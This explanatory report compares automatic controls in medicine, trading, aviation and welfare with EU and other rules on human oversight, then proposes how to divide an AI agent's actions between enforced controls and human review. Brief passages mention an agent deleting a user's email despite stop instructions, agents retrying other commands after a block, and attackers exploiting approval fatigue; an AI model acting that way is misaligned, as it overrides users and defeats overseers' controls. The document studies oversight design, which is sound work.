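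## Automatic controls in medicine, finance, aviation and welfare

Software that blocks every doubtful action will also block some that people need. Hospitals, stockbrokers, air forces and welfare agencies faced this problem years before coding agents existed, when they let software stop or overrule people. Their systems saved pilots who had lost consciousness, but also produced tens of thousands of false accusations of fraud.

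### A hard stop on two drugs

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the risk of bleeding. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial, with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, of software meant to keep clinicians from ordering both. One group worked under standard practice, and the other got a near hard stop. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, a doctor who hit this block had to call the pharmacy to continue with the prescription.

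The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it, so the hard stop roughly quadrupled the rate at which clinicians gave up the combination.

Penn Medicine reports that the university's ethics board still stopped the trial early, after six months, because four patients had received necessary treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and none were harmed.

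That is about one delay for every 50 alerts. Whether that was too many depends on how many serious bleeds the hard stop prevented, which the main measure didn't show because it covered only what clinicians ordered. It also couldn't detect wrongful blocks, because a clinician giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed counted as a success.

Even a narrow rule about two named drugs had exceptions, because a few patients needed the second drug immediately. Penn's hospitals later switched to a system in which a pharmacist calls any doctor who orders both drugs to discuss whether to change the prescription. The software still detects every such order, but the doctor no longer has to start the call.

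The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a deny rule against one dangerous command. If the rule wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually only has to retry. The harm could be much greater if the agent is trying to restore a crashed payment system, and a company that only counts blocked commands would never find out. The trial is a good reason to check what happened to the work after each block.

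### Limits on orders that software sends

A stockbroker's software can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to read one. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they are entered, including orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders outside set limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

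Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lacked some of these controls on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new code for Knight's order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.

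The old function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had retested the function since. When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders over and over. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It ultimately lost more than $460 million.

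Knight's staff had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw on the main risk-monitoring screen that large positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and they began to malfunction too.

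The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. Even a person who was watching closely, knew the limit and had a button to halt trading would have been much too slow.

Human checking could have helped earlier, though. The SEC wrote that simply double-checking the installation could have averted the episode. Confirming that eight servers have the same code is a short, well-defined task, and far easier than watching a stream of orders for something unusual.

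The Knight case is strong evidence of what can happen without an enforced limit, but weaker evidence that the market access rule works, because nobody has published a count of the errors that limits at other brokers have stopped. Limits also don't help if they are set too high. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a later case in which a firm set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective" and disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

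Certification did not help Knight either. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm complied with the new rule, mostly by listing the existing controls and confirming that each one worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply. The rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. He believed the statement did so and did not notice the error. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

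This case applies to AI agents more directly than the other three. An order limit works without any judgement about why the software is trading, and a company can cap an agent's spending or record deletions in the same way. Such a cap would not, however, stop one harmful action that stays within the limit. It also matters where the limit is applied. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the router, but the router created the bad orders afterwards. Checking only the task that a user gives an agent would leave a similar gap, because the harm can arise in the steps the agent adds.

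### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Warning systems have saved many lives, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

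The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the controls instead. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

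Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, Lockheed Martin counts one save and the Air Force Safety Center counts three. Still, the overall result is hard to dismiss. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by engineers building an open-source version, reports that the F-16 had gone more than eight years without a crash of this kind since the system's installation.

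The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims. The first is to do no harm, so the system switches itself off if it can't verify its sensor readings. The second is to avoid interfering with normal flying. If it is unclear whether the danger is real, the system does nothing.

The reason for this order is that pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and so lose its protection. An unnecessary pull-up can also disorient a pilot. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when a pilot who was going to pull up would already have done so. Getting this right took years of adjustment. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes to the predicted paths, recovery manoeuvre and altitude margins that were meant to widen protection while reducing nuisance activations.

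The test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insist on having the final say over their aircraft. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog as saying that in testing even a slight movement of the controls in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through the minimum safe altitude. A disoriented pilot might easily make such a movement. The system in service does have an override, but these tests suggest that an override should take a deliberate act, and a single keystroke at a permission prompt is not deliberate enough.

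The system protects only aircraft fitted with it. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work on fitting the system to its jets. The two sides were still testing the software in October, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Few dangers in an AI agent's work are as easy to define as a mountain on a map. Deleting a user's whole home folder is nearly as clear a danger, but cancelling a job that might not be the user's is much less clear. An agent may also respond to a block by trying a different command, a problem that software for pulling up an aircraft doesn't face.

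The ranking of aims doesn't necessarily carry over to AI agents either. Doing nothing when in doubt makes sense when a trained pilot is flying, because the pilot will usually avoid the ground anyway. When an agent works unattended, nobody is there to correct what the control lets through, so blocking doubtful actions may be better.

### Fraud findings without an investigator

In late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It could take a case from the first suspicion of fraud to the collection of money with no person involved. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the steps:

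1. The software found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a claimant's eligibility, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
3. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
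4. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could take tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not determine intent and treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as proof of it. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, after an examiner opened a fraud case, the software posted a questionnaire to her online account, but she says she didn't see it. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

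Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, or about 34,000, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier review of a smaller set had found 93% to be wrong. The software had no information about intent, and in most of the reversed cases it was right that the claimant had been overpaid but wrong that they had meant to cheat.

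The software passed another 22,589 of the cases to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those, a lower rate than for the software alone but still a high one. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped. One likely reason for their high error rate is that staff could decide cases using the software's decision rules, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and people who have to apply a bad rule will mostly repeat its mistakes.

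A consulting firm had advised the agency to let the software recommend decisions and have an examiner make them. But under that proposal, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. This would have made agreeing the easier choice every time, which is likely to produce automation bias.

Claimants could appeal, but appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Many people learned of the accusation after the deadline. The state's auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings that were appealed stood, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency could have taken that as a sign that the rule itself was faulty.

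Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made a simpler mistake on a larger scale. It looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by averaging their yearly income across every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

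The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that this method, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In the scheme's online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people, according to a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). People who received a notice had to prove they did not owe the money. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016.

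Heavy public criticism had begun by then, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. It later cancelled every debt based on averaging. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the commission's estimate that the scheme, which was meant to save money, cost the government A$565 million overall.

More staff could have caught some of these errors by asking for payslips, but they could not have fixed the averaging method, which gives the same wrong answer no matter who does the calculation. The commission therefore recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that it consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

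AI agents that process benefit claims or insurance cases could repeat these failures directly. Permission checkers are less comparable. Like MiDAS, they have to act on missing information, such as when a user never said whether the agent may publish a file. But MiDAS treated silence as guilt and took people's wages, whereas a checker that treats silence as a refusal leaves the file unpublished, and the user can still approve it.

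### Who pays for a wrong decision

Four cases with known outcomes can't prove which features of a control matter most, but they differ in ways that help explain the results.

| Control | What triggers it | Cost of a wrong decision | How someone can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop on two drugs | An order for both | Late treatment | The doctor calls the pharmacy |
| Market access limits | Orders above a set size or total | A missed or late trade | The broker adjusts the limit |
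| Auto GCAS | A predicted path into the ground | A brief, unwanted climb | The pilot overrides it |
| MiDAS | A wage mismatch, then silence or certain answers | Penalties and lost wages | The claimant appeals within 30 days |

The first three controls react to things software can measure directly, such as a drug order or an altitude. MiDAS started from a measurable mismatch but used it to infer a person's intentions. Permission checkers do both, since they have to recognise destructive commands and infer what the user meant to authorise.

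Mistakes also affected different people. Pilots could switch off a system that annoyed them, so its designers had a strong reason to reduce false activations. Claimants could not switch off MiDAS, and the agency running it was collecting money from them. A coding agent's user notices wrong blocks at once, but a harmful action that the controls miss may affect a colleague or customer who never sees the settings. Complaints will therefore probably push designers to block less, and somebody has to deliberately look for the misses.

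That requires a person with the authority to change the rule and a reason to do so. Penn's hospitals replaced their hard stop within a few years, and Air Force engineers kept adjusting theirs. In Michigan, the agency wrote the decision rules, one contractor turned them into software and another managed the project. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but held that the agency's leaders should not face a jury over it. Responsibility for an AI agent's controls can be just as divided, because the supplier writes the default rules, an administrator edits them and each user adds exceptions.

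## What law and official guidance require of human oversight

The EU's AI Act makes both the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it, responsible for human oversight. The oversight rules cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include certain systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. An ordinary coding agent is not among them, so the Act doesn't require permission prompts for shell commands. The rules would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

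### Article 14 of the AI Act

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to supplement those requirements, not substitute for them.

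The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
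- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological weakness, automation bias, but making people aware of the bias does little to prevent it. In the laboratory, training about it reduced only one of two kinds of error. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at all levels of experience were significantly less accurate.

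The tools in clause (c) can also make decisions worse. In another study that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the button works. Summer Yue noticed within minutes that her agent was deleting her email, but she could not stop it from her phone. The requirement to halt "in a safe state" also matters, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in worse condition than before.

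None of the five paragraphs sets a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the stop button exists and that the overseers attended a course, but not whether they catch errors. Even a record of extra checks wouldn't show this, since most of the programmers who missed silent defects had done extra checks. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph gives regulators some basis for demanding an experiment with planted errors, but the Act doesn't require them to.

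### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Checking before acting is important because, as the EDPS points out, police may already have arrested and searched someone by the time a human assessment leads to that person's release.

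The benefit of a second person depends on how separate the two checks are. In the crew experiment, two people using a faulty aid made as many errors as one. *Recital 73* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the rule. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and automatic log entries may be enough to record both verifications. Those entries show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second compared the faces or just agreed with the first.

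The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom. It does not apply in these areas if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### When the rules start to apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them just before that. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

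| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before its compliance date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hiring system that a company installs in 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run indefinitely without meeting Article 14.

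### Why token review does not satisfy the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The exceptions include contractual necessity and explicit consent, but in both cases the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

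Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to an earlier stage, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

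The EDPS reaches a similar view on practical grounds, although it says it is not offering a legal interpretation. It considers a process automated in effect if reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It wants deployers to presume that a system is deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a risk-assessment tool at Durham Constabulary, an English police force. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

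Reviewers' working conditions are better evidence of whether review is a formality than how often they agree with the tool, since the tool may usually be right. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. An adviser who is forbidden to change the category lacks the authority that the 2018 guidelines require.

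Article 22 may become weaker because the European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing wording applies for now.

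Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and get human intervention. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a token click does not count as human involvement.

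### Guidance on AI agents

Official guidance on agents is mostly voluntary, and it generally recommends human approval only at selected points. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations decide in advance which actions need approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list its four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set. Software can recognise some irreversible actions from a list, but recognising unusual behaviour requires a detector, which can fail unnoticed.

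The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing agents concludes that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, and describes approval fatigue as a sign that this kind of oversight is "already showing strain".

The companion report takes this point from submissions to the US standards institute, NIST, in which Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Both companies sell agents and would benefit from rules that require fewer prompts. Their view agrees with the experiments, but the report's endorsement adds no new measurement. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to exploit the weakness by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking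 summaries.

As an alternative, the companion report recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. People might approve some actions beforehand, monitor others as they happen and review the rest in batches. Developers could relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if "reliable" means that the agent has a record of causing little harm. A record of many approvals would not be enough, because tired reviewers also approve many actions.

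The cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly published guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. These rules require suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm.

Australia's government also funded *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems in which several agents interact, though it is not official policy. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. They also point out that a company can impose controls on every agent only while it governs all of them. Once its agents interact with those of a supplier or a stranger, the company cannot impose some of the necessary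 controls or operate any stop button for the other party's agents.

### Whether the rules leave room for enforced controls

None of these rules requires a person to approve each action of an agent, and several encourage limits that software applies. They differ in how much they leave to the person:

| Rule | Human review | Enforced controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Requires that people can oversee, override and stop the system | Permits them, but not as a complete substitute |
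| GDPR, Article 22 | Requires real human involvement in serious decisions about people, with exceptions | Discourages automatic blocks that are themselves such decisions |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Calls for approval at chosen checkpoints | Encourages them, especially for stopping an agent |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | Recommends review according to risk | Recommends them, starting with minimal access for the agent |

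The AI Act comes closest to asking for enforced controls in Recital 73, under which oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A sandbox fits that description well. But recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create duties, and Article 14 still requires that people can oversee the system. A provider could therefore use a sandbox to cut the number of decisions that reach a person, but not to remove the person altogether. The American market access rule is much firmer because it requires brokers to have limits that block orders automatically.

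Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to most controls on agents. When a sandbox blocks an agent's network access, for example, nobody's legal position changes. But the same technique may produce a restricted automated decision when the block seriously affects a person, such as when software freezes a customer's bank account because a payment looks suspicious.

Guidance on stopping agents is more specific. IMDA studied how its framework would apply to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, and recommended that kill switches run separately from the agent so that it cannot tamper with them. Yue, by contrast, had typed her instructions to stop into the agent's own conversation. China's cybersecurity standards committee also calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. A circuit breaker that trips at a set limit is an enforced control, but one-click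 control still depends on someone paying attention.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. Second, the policies appear to provide a safeguard, which lends legitimacy to faulty or controversial systems that an agency might otherwise have to fix or abandon.

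The experiments on automation bias support the first point, as does a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that the EDPS describes. The study tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A person may therefore fail to correct a biased system even when alert and well informed.

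The second point is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without a reviewer to point to. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to find its defects later.

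Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would probably have helped in Michigan, where even a small trial would have shown that an unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of intent to commit fraud. The remedy works less well for software that changes every few weeks, because the evidence could be out of date before anyone approved it. It also depends on experiments that resemble the real work, and most existing ones do not. But an agency can ask for evidence of a catch rate without holding a public vote, and that part of the proposal could also apply to a private company's agents.

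### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver watched a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that US accident investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber had not done enough to keep drivers watching. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish's argument fits this case only in part, because an attentive driver might well have braked in time. But Uber had given one person a long, mostly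 uneventful watch, and people reliably get worse at that kind of task as it goes on.

A permission prompt can shift blame in the same way, because it leaves a record that the developer approved the command. If the command destroys a customer's data, the record makes the developer look responsible, even if the prompt was the 200th of the day and didn't show what the command would do. Similar records may matter under the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. A warning to "remain aware" of automation bias could then be used against an overseer who missed an error.

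Responsibility should match the power each person had. A developer who switched off the sandbox chose that risk, but one who approved an unreadable command had much less choice than the people who designed the approval prompt.

### What a higher catch rate does not replace

Human review has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain circumstances that the forms didn't cover and have a person consider them. Many people think that treating someone with dignity requires this, even if a machine would have reached the same decision. Article 22 partly reflects that view, since its rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply even when the machine is right. A named official also gives the public someone to question.

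Suppose software wrongly refuses 3 in 100 eligible claimants and human officials wrongly refuse 5. Requiring human decisions would mean that two more people in every 100 eligible claimants were wrongly refused. Some would accept those extra errors so that every claimant gets a hearing, while others would say that an agency respects claimants most by getting the decision right. More evidence about catch rates cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the process is for.

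An agency can often let software decide the clear cases and give anyone refused a prompt hearing before a person who can reverse the decision. This keeps most of the software's accuracy and gives people a chance to be heard. A reviewer who clicks through 200 refusals a day provides neither, because the claimants never speak to anyone and the reviewer rarely changes the result.

These reasons also apply much more strongly to some decisions than to others. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a sandbox blocks a shell command, and the developer can contest the block by changing a setting. A benefit claimant has to appeal, and many in Michigan learned of the accusation too late to do so.

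## Dividing decisions between enforced controls and human review

Since the law rarely requires a person to approve each action an agent takes, most companies can choose where to use human review. For each kind of action, they can have software block it, let a permission checker decide, ask a person to approve it, or let it run and audit a sample later. Several frameworks for making this choice appeared in 2026. They overlap a good deal and rest more on argument than on tests.

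### Assigning each kind of action

It helps to list an agent's actions by their effects, such as sending money out of the company, because an agent can often produce the same effect with several tools. Four questions then settle where most of them belong:

1. Can software check the limit exactly? If so, write a fixed rule. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is exact, but "don't be too generous" is not.
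2. Can someone undo the harm soon enough and at a bearable cost? If so, let the action run within the fixed limits and audit a sample later. If not, see whether a delay, a backup or a trial run would make it reversible.
3. Does a person know something relevant that the software doesn't? If someone can write that knowledge down, give it to the permission checker. Otherwise, ask the person.
4. How often does the action occur? Multiply the number of requests by the minutes a careful review takes. If the total exceeds the reviewers' time, narrow what the agent may do until it fits.

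Some actions are hard to undo and have no exact limit, and a person can judge them no better than software can. A permission checker can decide whether to allow these actions if tests show that it catches most of the bad cases. Otherwise, the agent should not be able to take them, because a reviewer without the necessary information adds little except a record of approval.

For a coding agent, the answers might look like this:

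| Action | Reason | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Sending code to a site that isn't on the company's list | Exact limit, hard to undo | Fixed block |
| Editing files under version control | Easy to undo | Later audit |
| Deleting old files within a scope the user has stated | Needs judgement, but the scope is in writing | Permission checker |
| Cancelling a job whose owner isn't on record | The user may know whose it is | Person |
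| Releasing software to customers | Rare, hard to undo, depends on business circumstances | Person |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because an error that can be undone causes only a loss that can be recovered from. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* grades twelve classes of action partly by reversibility. Opening a pull request is reversible, merging code is semi-reversible, and notifying a customer is hard to reverse. Creating subagents is at the top of the scale because it can amplify other risks.

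Designers can often make an action more reversible. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action runs, so the user can cancel it but doesn't have to approve it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also covers decisions that can't wait for a person, such as when a company needs to cut off a computer that is leaking data. A person can decide in advance which actions the software may take and within what limits, then audit those actions afterwards. If an attacker can influence the information behind a decision and there is no reliable independent check, the framework lets the machine advise but leaves the decision and the action to a person.

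A few other decisions also stay with people, regardless of the answers to the four questions. They include whether to change a limit, accept a remaining risk, replace a model, disable a control or close an incident. These decisions are rare, so they should cause little fatigue.

Software can postpone a decision instead of allowing or blocking an action immediately. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) adds a category for actions that should wait. If an agent tries to replace a system's passwords outside the usual maintenance window, for example, the software pauses the action until more information arrives, which is better than asking a reviewer to guess.

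*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. The categories in Yan's experiment were probably too coarse, since three of the four covered both necessary and overreaching actions. Rules for specific recipients, amounts or purposes might have let more people choose something firmer than "ask".

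*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that already divide the work roughly this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules against the most dangerous commands and leave routine work to Claude Code's checker. One of them switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code. At the software company Gusto, a cloud engineer checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic published these stories to promote auto mode, so they show that the division is workable but provide little evidence about whether it is safe.

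### What an approval screen should show

When a request does reach a person, the screen has to show the information they need to judge it. The most direct evidence comes from the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 participants made a total of 960 decisions. Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 24.2% with a screen that stated the combined consequence of the agent's steps.

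That screen showed the user's original restriction word for word and listed the exact tool, file and recipient. One statement then described the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps, with links to the supporting records. In the invoice example, reviewers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement did not label this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction.

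Hossain and colleagues also measured how well reviewers understood the requests and how demanding they found the work:

| Display | Comprehension score | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57% | 27 |
| Exact details | 68% | 32 |
| Full log | 77% | 44 |
| Consequence stated | 82% | 43 |

The plain prompt required the least work but was also the least understood. The experiment provides much stronger evidence for giving reviewers the facts than for arranging them in a consequence screen, because the screen's advantage over a full log of the same facts was uncertain.

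The consequence screen seemed to help most in long workflows. At the end of 12 steps, reviewers approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the screen and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either display. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made the reviewers look better than they would in practice. With the consequence screen, they also refused 17 of the 120 legitimate requests. At the same rates, someone who received 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, would refuse about 140 legitimate ones to catch seven or eight unsafe ones. Few people would keep refusing that many legitimate requests. Suppose they became one standard deviation more reluctant to refuse, a shift in the direction that visual search experiments have found, but could still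 distinguish legitimate requests from unsafe ones equally well. They would then refuse only about 19 legitimate requests but catch about four of the ten unsafe ones.

Hossain and colleagues also recruited participants through social media, and they call their analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

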